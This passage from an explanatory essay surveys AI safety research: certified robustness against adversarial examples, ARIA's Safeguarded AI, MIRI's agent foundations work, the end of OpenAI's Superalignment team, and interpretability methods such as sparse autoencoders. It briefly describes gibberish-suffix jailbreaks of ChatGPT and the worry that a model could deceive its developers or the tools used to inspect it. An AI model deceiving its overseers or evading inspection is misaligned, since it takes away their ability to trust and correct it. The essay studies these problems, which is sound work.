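Smoothing's votes also take a lot of computation. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers typically test smoothing on 1 percent of the ImageNet validation images to save time. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the work is easy to divide among many processors and needs only enough memory to hold the network. Bound propagation takes one pass but uses so much memory that it limits the size of the network.

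Li and colleagues collected the best results up to early 2023 on three standard image datasets: MNIST (small grey handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories). The 2026 figures come from Melis and colleagues.

| Images | Limit on the change | Certified accuracy, early 2023 | Accuracy against known attacks, early 2023 | Certified accuracy, 2026 |
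|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, 0.3 | 94.02% | 96.34% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, 8/255 | 40.39% | 71.29% | 35.84% |
| ImageNet | ℓ<sub>2</sub>, 2.0 | 30.4% | no figure for this limit | no figure for this limit |

MNIST is nearly solved, but it is unusually easy. Most of its pixels are almost black or white, so a network can undo a change of 0.3 by rounding. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) concludes that interval-based training has probably reached its maximum on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the 2026 result is below the 2023 record because Melis and colleagues used ordinary ReLU networks, while the record came from a specially designed Lipschitz network. They did improve on other ReLU networks. With a limit of 2/255, a change that people would struggle to see, they certified 65.08 percent.

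Progress has been faster for ℓ<sub>2</sub> changes. Lipschitz networks used to have at most about 32 million weights, and making them bigger soon stopped helping. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a way to keep the layers distance-preserving during training with less computation, and built networks with one to two billion weights. On ImageNet, these networks raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 by up to 8 percent over earlier Lipschitz networks, and the gains had not levelled off. This is good evidence that the subfield was still advancing in 2026, at least on one of its own measures.

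### Large images

For a fixed radius, an ℓ<sub>2</sub> certificate also covers smaller changes per value as images get larger. Changing each of *d* values by ε produces an ℓ<sub>2</sub> distance of ε√*d*, so a certificate of radius *R* covers changes to the whole picture only up to *R*/√*d* per value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the radius of 1.16 from the example above covers changes of about five brightness steps out of 255. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values, so the same radius covers less than one step. Even the ImageNet radius of 2.0 in the table covers only 1.3 steps.

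Large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, which offsets part of the loss. But changing the method of measurement doesn't remove the problem. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting an ℓ<sub>2</sub> radius can still give the best available ℓ<sub>∞</sub> guarantees.

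### Doubts and replies

In 2020 Carlini still wrote that he believed in research on robust classifiers. Two years later, his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* was much gloomier. He contrasted the progress in image generation since 2014 with how little had changed for adversarial examples since 2013. He also compared his field with cryptography, where the AES cipher was "basically perfect" within six years. He complained that his own colleagues, after a longer period, "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

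The comparison is a little unfair, because cryptographers can choose a cipher for its resistance to attack, whereas someone defending an image classifier needs one that still recognises images correctly. Carlini also made an exception for certification. He was most surprised that anyone had certified robustness on ImageNet at all. One of his slides compared six years of specially trained robust networks with a single diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. In randomized smoothing, such a model can clean up the noisy copies of an image before an ordinary classifier labels them.

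His slides listed three possible goals: general robustness, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. He wrote "we still have a chance" beside only the last. He asked for more work on real systems, where researchers can say who the attacker is and what they want. This comes close to revising the field's ambition, because certification had promised worst-case robustness.

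Mangal and colleagues answered such doubts in 2023, but first conceded that companies were deploying vulnerable models anyway and that few used certified defences. Critics also said that the standard limit on changes was too strict in one way and too loose in another, since real attackers don't keep their changes invisible but seldom control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues replied that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, and that researchers can extend the same methods to other changes, for example by limiting how far an attacker can rotate the picture. Nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", and if a second neural network judges the similarity, the attacker can fool both networks.

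Mangal and colleagues also denied that robustness must reduce accuracy. If pictures with different labels are always at least 2ε apart, a function exists that is perfectly accurate and easy to certify at radius ε. But this doesn't show that training will find such a function, and a certified accuracy of 40 percent on CIFAR-10 suggests that training was far from finding it. They recommended Lipschitz networks as the most promising route. Several of them worked on such networks, and two later helped to build LipNeXt, so they had a stake in the advice, but it has held up fairly well.

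Cullen and colleagues objected at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that a certificate guarantees only that small changes to the input won't change the answer, which may be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would earn a certificate for every picture. Researchers running a test know the right labels and count only the correct answers, but a company using the system doesn't know the labels. An adversarial example can also receive a certificate, so a certificate can't show whether someone has tampered with the input. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates could help attackers by showing which small changes are not worth trying. They fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to drop other precautions, and call the likely result "security theater".

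The point Cullen and colleagues make about tampering is weaker than it looks. If an attacker moves an image by at most ε and the altered image receives a certificate of radius ε, the original lies within that radius, so the network gives both images the same answer and the attack fails. An adversarial example can be certified only if the attacker moved the image further than the certified radius. They accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within a known limit, so the dispute is about how many attackers would. When the limit is a brightness step or two, anyone willing to use a visible sticker can ignore it.

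Their worry about the word "guarantee" is more convincing. A certificate holds only within stated limits, which should prevent the overclaiming Carlini described, but sales material can easily omit those limits.

### Was it a retrenchment?

Mangal and colleagues estimated that more than 8,000 papers on adversarial robustness would have appeared on the preprint server arXiv by 2024. The wider field clearly became very large, but this figure is a running total that covers attacks and uncertified defences as well as certificates. It would not show a decline in yearly output or in certification's share of it.

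In February 2019 DARPA (2019) announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop "a new generation of defenses". Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Unlike Jack Schwartz's cuts to expert systems, this drop came because the programme was finishing. DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, and the same budget proposal included $310 million for another DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI.

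GARD delivered less than its name suggests. It aimed to establish theoretical foundations and defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* page lists the programme's results as a platform for testing defences, a toolbox for developers, a set of images with adversarial patches and some deliberately simple defences to practise on. These are useful, especially given Carlini's complaints about poor testing, but none of them guarantees robustness. Since GARD covered defences of all kinds, its end is also only indirect evidence about certification.

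The best yearly record of how many people work in the subfield is the number of teams in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which submit programs that try to prove properties of networks or find counterexamples. Eight teams took part in 2020, twelve in 2021 and eleven in 2022 (Brix, Müller and colleagues, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, 2023). The number fell to seven in 2023 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, 2023) and was eight in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, 2024). Eight teams entered again in 2025, but one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,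 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen programs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

The apparent dip and recovery rests on small numbers, which reflect the effort of entering as much as interest. By 2022 the organisers had noticed that more and more teams were registering without submitting anything, and they suspected that the growing list of tasks put them off. That list grew from 5 sets of tasks in 2020 to 30 in 2026. AI has since made entering easier. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, was written over two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it beat tools that research groups had spent years building. An older program from the same university came eleventh.

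The networks in the tasks are still small. Many have a few thousand to a few million weights, and the largest has 138 million, far fewer than a modern language model. The organisers of both the 2025 and 2026 competitions called neural network verification an open problem. Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the running program, because many methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In 2026 the organisers had to rewrite their rules for counterexamples that depend on this rounding.

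Meanwhile, attackers found language models a more rewarding target. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that adding a string of apparent gibberish to a request could make ChatGPT give answers its developers had trained it to refuse. Carlini also attacked language models that year. Certificates are much harder to define for chatbots, because an attacker can type anything, which leaves no natural limit on the change, and because a request has many acceptable answers instead of one correct label. Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions in a text. These suit a spam filter better than a chatbot, since an attacker can rewrite a whole request without changing its meaning. Some researchers looked to interpretability for guarantees about language models instead.

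Certified robustness therefore lost some of its importance, but it did not clearly lose resources. The traceable funding ended on schedule, participation in the competition recovered, and researchers were still setting records in 2026. Their claims became more modest. Others had offered certified robustness as an end to the arms race between attacks and defenses, but in 2023 its defenders were presenting it as a minimum requirement. This was a mild retrenchment in goals, and there is little evidence of any other kind.

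### Safeguarded AI

A newer attempt at guarantees has changed course more openly. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published the plan for its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024 and backed it with £59 million. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful safety-critical work, such as running an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. People would supply a mathematical model of the system and a specification of acceptable behaviour, for instance an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI would have to prove that its solution met the specification, and a "gatekeeper" would check the proof before anything ran. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would help build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

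Such a proof can cover what the AI produces, like software or a control system, without covering the AI's internal workings. This avoids much of the difficulty of certifying a large network. A program can be specified exactly, unlike a task such as recognising pandas. The guarantee still depends on the model and the specification, and an error in either can make a valid proof worthless.

ARIA planned to spend £18 million on machine-learning research to develop AI systems that could do this work. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it cancelled the selection of a team. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. He thought he would probably have chosen no team. ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit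 for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later dropped a second planned call, for demonstrations in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives another reason for the change, which is that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed eight new projects, sharing £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. One aim is to protect code on millions of Android devices.

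ARIA says it still believes in the programme's vision, and it now intends the tools to do more than originally planned. But the programme's goal is now to verify particular products, rather than to change how the world deploys powerful AI. The programme lost no funding in the change, which was unusual because faster progress in AI was a large part of the reason for it. The new goal is easier to test, since a proof about a piece of software either passes the checker or doesn't. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

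## Two alignment programmes that their organisations ended

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Safeguarded AI tried to get useful work out of an AI without solving this problem. Two other programmes took it on directly, for AI much more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on it for about twenty years and then gave up most of its research. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 with a four-year deadline and closed it after ten months.

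### Trusting a smarter successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. He soon decided this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

From 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked mainly on agent foundations, a mathematical theory of systems that choose actions to reach goals. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that researchers should develop basic concepts that would help with any design, because nobody knew how advanced AI would be designed.

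One problem was how an AI could trust a successor smarter than itself. An AI that rewrites its own program in effect builds a successor, and a safeguard lasts only if every version passes it on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, traces the basic form of this problem, called the tiling agents problem, to a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action achieves its goal. The agent is deciding whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. Because the successor is smarter, the agent can't predict what it will do, and knows only that the successor will have a proof in *T* that its action works. Let φ be the statement that a particular action works, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". To approve the successor, the agent has to prove □φ → φ (if *T* proves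 φ, then φ is true) for actions it hasn't examined.

This looks harmless, but Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules it out. *T* can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ:

1. Using self-reference, one can write a sentence ψ that *T* proves equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. If *T* proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, by step 1. It proves □ψ as well, because it can check its own proofs, and the two together give φ. *T* can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
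3. Now suppose *T* proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1 that is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ and therefore □ψ. With step 3, it proves φ.

If *T* could prove that everything it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The agent can approve only actions it could have proved safe without the successor, so it gains nothing from the successor's intelligence.

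One partial solution is to give the first agent a stronger system that assumes *T* is reliable. That agent can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but the successor can approve only a third agent with a weaker system, so the chain stops after a fixed number of generations. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) avoids the obstacle by allowing the second agent to think but not to act, and concedes that the problem is much harder if that agent must act. Work on the obstacle has continued outside MIRI. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief are subject to it, and proposes two that aren't.

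*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that AI's recent successes came from statistical learning rather than logic. A neural network doesn't prove anything before it acts, so a solution to the tiling problem would not tell its developers what to do. MIRI replied that it wanted to clear up confusion about what alignment means, much as physicists needed Newton's mechanics before anyone could plan a flight to the Moon. That is a reasonable aim, but progress towards it is hard to measure. Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, accepted that for now people had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with few working demonstrations to support them.

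### The directions begun in 2017

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research alongside agent foundations. Nate Soares, then its executive director, wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. The new method was meant to be as widely applicable but transparent from the start. It did not have to compete with existing methods, and Soares warned that it would not soon be able to do tasks such as sorting cat pictures. The work involved writing software, so MIRI could use good engineers as well as the unusual mathematicians that agent foundations required. MIRI kept the results private by default.

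In 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". MIRI had planned to hire about ten research staff in two years, and by December 2019 it had added eight, doubling its research team, according to MIRI (2019). Its spending more than tripled between 2017 and 2020.

A year later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because they thought advanced AI might arrive before the research was finished. He didn't know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments. MIRI's leaders were no more hopeful about most other groups' approaches.

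With this, the people who had designed the research clearly revised their ambitions. The change did not apply to MIRI's agent foundations team, which stayed the same size over the next two years, although MIRI did not try to expand it.

### The 2024 change of strategy

The larger change came in January 2024, when MIRI put policy first, public communication second and research third. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore press governments for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon wrote that MIRI changed course then mainly because recent language models had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and because the public and politicians had proved more receptive to warnings. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed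 in a footnote. She thought research was what MIRI did best and should remain a substantial focus.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's charitable status with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said he still considered the team's existence a net benefit.

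The 2024 closure differed from the 2020 admission because the researchers affected had not given up. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of a job for just over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on the decision itself, then on grant applications and job-hunting. He planned to keep working on the tiling problem and had opened a page where readers could pay him directly. He also thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed its research by cutting researchers off from outside feedback, though others at MIRI disagreed.

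Alex Appel, another mathematician who had worked with MIRI, found a job with the American sister project of ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit (ALTER, 2024).

In 2026 three of MIRI's former researchers, Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, joined a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a nonprofit whose founders came from Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team has five members and plans to recruit more. It is continuing MIRI's line of work, including research on when one agent can trust another. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant more than twenty times MIRI's annual budget, but the money is for the whole organisation, including its experimental work.

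Jeremy Gillen, one of the five, agrees with much of MIRI's reasoning. He thinks agent foundations is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that work to delay it generally matters more. He disagrees with MIRI's leaders mainly about whether anyone should continue the research in case superintelligence comes later.

### MIRI's money

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from MIRI's tax filings:

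| Year | Contributions ($ million) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 2021 | 25.8 | 6.8 |
| 2022 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 6.5 |

Contributions to MIRI more than tripled in 2021, the year after Soares admitted failure, to about $25.8 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. Both had supported MIRI before, and cryptocurrency prices were high, so the gifts don't show that donors rewarded the admission. The remaining $5.8 million probably included part of a $7.7 million grant that the foundation Open Philanthropy had awarded in 2020, before the admission.

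The low figures from 2022 to 2024 are also a poor measure of what donors thought. The investor had spread the gift over five years, and MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025 because it didn't need the money. MIRI (2024) said it did not know how many funders of its research would also pay for policy and communications.

In December 2025, MIRI raised $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a fund matched $1.6 million of it. More than half the donors were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money. MIRI then received $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz is also the main backer of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which funds Resolution. His money therefore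 supports both MIRI's campaign and the research MIRI gave up.

MIRI's spending fell by 31 percent between 2020 and 2022, but had recovered to about $7.1 million by 2025, according to MIRI (2025). Headcount data are less complete. MIRI's team was largest in 2020. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives 32 employees for 2022, but tax filings count everyone who worked there at any time in the year. By late 2025 about seven people worked on communications, others worked on governance, and MIRI supported only "a small amount" of alignment research in-house. MIRI kept up its spending, largely by drawing on reserves from the 2021 gifts, while it cut back its research programme.

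### Superalignment's promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Developers usually trained chatbots to behave well by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this would fail once AI systems were much smarter than the people judging them. The team planned to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems.

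To make the first such system trustworthy, the team planned to use AI to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone, and to study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for worrying activity inside the network. It would also test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected them.

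OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, by mid-2027, and admitted that success was not guaranteed. It added in a footnote that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities. MIRI never set a deadline or test of this kind for its research.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, led the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. This covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's capacity then grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2 percent of the total. Some readers took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The announcement also didn't give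 a schedule. The promise could mean 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year, and one insider told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that nobody had explained which was right.

### How the team ended

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In its experiments a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. By then Sutskever had stopped working at OpenAI. In November, as a board member, he had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

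Sutskever formally left OpenAI in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share of computing power. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. Most of them thought the problem grew worse after November 2023, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share, and one said the problem had existed from the beginning.

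Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and set out a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theorising about future ones. Their approach explains why they might not have wanted the team as it was, but it isn't an assessment of the team's research. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the computing power.

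Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people on a disappointed team may judge their treatment harshly. But their accounts match what Leike said under his own name. The promise was worded so vaguely that OpenAI could perhaps have argued that it still had three years to deliver the rest, and that other teams' alignment work counted too.

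Leike joined Anthropic, a rival company, to continue working on alignment, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. The people OpenAI reassigned are harder to trace, so it is unclear how much of the research continued there. OpenAI later broke up two other teams with related purposes. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* describes how the company absorbed its AGI readiness team into other teams when Brundage left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI also reassigned the seven members of a team created in 2024 to promote the company's mission.

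### What a donor or student could learn

Soares's admission in 2020 is credible because he had little to gain from telling donors that an expensive project they had paid for had not worked. But MIRI had kept the research secret, so a student couldn't tell which ideas to avoid. Whether another group should try again depended on whether the theory was wrong or MIRI had carried out a good idea badly. Soares did not know which was true, and outsiders had no means of investigating. DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, published the experiments behind its change of course in 2025.

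Agent foundations is easier to assess because much of the work is public. Even so, readers of the 2024 announcement asked MIRI for a proper review of what it had achieved. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked why a donor should choose MIRI over similar groups. One employee, speaking personally, replied that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time", because it produced good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That defends the team's influence but doesn't show that the work brought anyone closer to aligning an AI.

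MIRI's decisions also depended on how soon it expected AGI. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. A donor who expected it in thirty years could agree with MIRI about the research's slow progress and still fund it.

Outsiders learned much less about the research itself from the end of Superalignment. OpenAI closed the team with more than three-quarters of its time left and, by most accounts, hadn't given it the promised resources, so a student had no reason to conclude that its approach couldn't work. Resolution is now pursuing a similar idea. In its founding statement, it argues for combining theory with automation and proposes investing heavily in AI systems that speed up alignment research.

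Outsiders could learn how little a company's promise might be worth without a schedule or published accounts. A donor who had decided in 2023 that, because OpenAI was paying for alignment work, independent groups no longer needed money had good reason to reconsider. A student choosing between laboratories could ask who decides each quarter how many chips the safety team gets, and whether the team would keep them if its most senior supporter left.

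## Interpretability: the promise of full understanding, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI's Superalignment team had hoped to automate the search for worrying activity inside a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, had the more ambitious goal of understanding the whole network well enough to know that nothing in it was hidden.

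Chris Olah, who led much of this work at Google, OpenAI and then Anthropic, compared it to recovering a program's source code. Programmers write source code in a form people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, which contains instructions for the machine. With patience, an engineer who has only the binary can often work out what the program does. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* treats a network's weights as such a binary, though nobody ever wrote the source code, since training goes straight from a goal to a set of weights. In a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he said the goal was to "take those neural network parameters and turn them into something like source code".

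Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah and was about to join DeepMind, told the podcast AXRP in February 2023 that he held himself to an "extremely high standard". He said, "I want to actually understand what the internal cognition of the system is."

Researchers set such a high standard because they worried about deception. A model that was deceiving its developers would presumably behave well whenever they tested it, so they would have to look inside. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped that listing all of a model's features, the basic things a network represents, would give them confidence that it would never "deliberately deceive" or manipulate people. With a complete list, researchers could begin to show that a network contains no machinery for deception. An incomplete list gives much weaker assurance, because it might omit a dangerous feature.

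This was a hope rather than a forecast, and Elhage and colleagues admitted that it was unclear how anyone could show it had been achieved. Olah had already described a limit. According to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought developers could inspect an AI before releasing it and start again if it had learned something dangerous, but only if the AI wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools used to inspect it.

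### Features and circuits

In *Zoom In*, the subfield's founding essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, one neuron at a time. They used "feature" for something in the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head, and "circuit" for a group of features and the weights that connect them. In one circuit, a car-detecting neuron activates when windows appear at the top and wheels at the bottom.

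The researchers' most thorough example was a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. They generated images that made a neuron fire strongly, and these were full of curves. They looked at which photographs activated it, tested it on artificial curves and straight lines, and read the weights that fed into it. Finally, they set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. This is good evidence for the explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to produce a working copy. They still didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

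The evidence about the rest of the network was thinner. Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of looking at neurons had convinced them that the typical neuron was understandable, but they didn't report scores for a random sample. They also proposed that different networks learn the same features and circuits, but called their evidence for this "anecdotal". They labelled their main claims speculative and noted that many researchers were deeply sceptical that meaningful neurons existed.

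They had also found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them could represent any of 25 connections. Polysemantic neurons may arise when a network spreads a feature across neurons that mainly detect something else. This network had a car detector in one layer, but in the next it spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saved space, and called the arrangement superposition.

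Language models were harder to interpret. Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons corresponding cleanly to a single feature seemed to be rare in them. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time was therefore not going to work.

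### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is easiest to see geometrically. The activity of a layer with two neurons is a point on a plane, and each feature is a direction on that plane. Two features can have directions at right angles, so that neither affects the other, but a third will interfere with at least one of them.

Suppose the network stores features A, B and C as arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other. Each active feature adds its arrow to the layer's activity. The next layer reads a feature back by measuring how far the activity points along that feature's arrow. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature adds 1 to its own readout and −0.5 to each of the others. A ReLU then sets negative readouts to zero.

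| Active features | Readouts for A, B, C | After cutting off negatives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, both readouts are half what they should be. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the layer looks the same as when no feature is active.

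Whether superposition is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, and the network makes mistakes only on those. If it instead gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C, it would be wrong on about a third of the inputs that contain any feature. But if each feature is active half the time, superposition fails on 57 percent of such inputs.

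Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The 2026 textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rare features are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while common or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

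These experiments showed that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Superposition also isn't the only reason for a neuron to have several meanings. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a network that has to predict which of four equally likely symbols comes next, using one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first symbol, the network gets that one right and guesses among three otherwise, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two symbols, the network always guesses between two, and the error is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had spent a long time trying to build language models whose neurons each had one meaning, and gave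 up for this reason. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites later work in which neurons with several meanings arose by accident, even when there were enough neurons for each to have only one.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If nobody could build a language model whose neurons each represented one feature, researchers would have to find the features in an ordinary model after training. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how safety researchers borrowed the method from two areas of applied mathematics, compressed sensing and dictionary learning. Compressed sensing recovers a signal from fewer measurements than would normally be needed, which is often possible if most of the signal is zero. Dictionary learning finds a set of building blocks so that each example combines only a few of them.

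A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple form of dictionary learning. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of many. If **x** is the activity of one layer, the SAE works in two steps:

1. The encoder computes how active each feature is. For feature *i* this is *f<sub>i</sub>* = ReLU(**w**<sub>*i*</sub> · **x** + *b<sub>i</sub>*), so most features can be exactly zero.
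2. The decoder rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions, **x̂** = **b** + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>* **d**<sub>*i*</sub>, where each **d**<sub>*i*</sub> has length 1.

Training adjusts the weights of both to reduce

*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum is a penalty on active features, and *λ* sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of thousands of features at once to reconstruct the activity, and nobody would learn anything from them.

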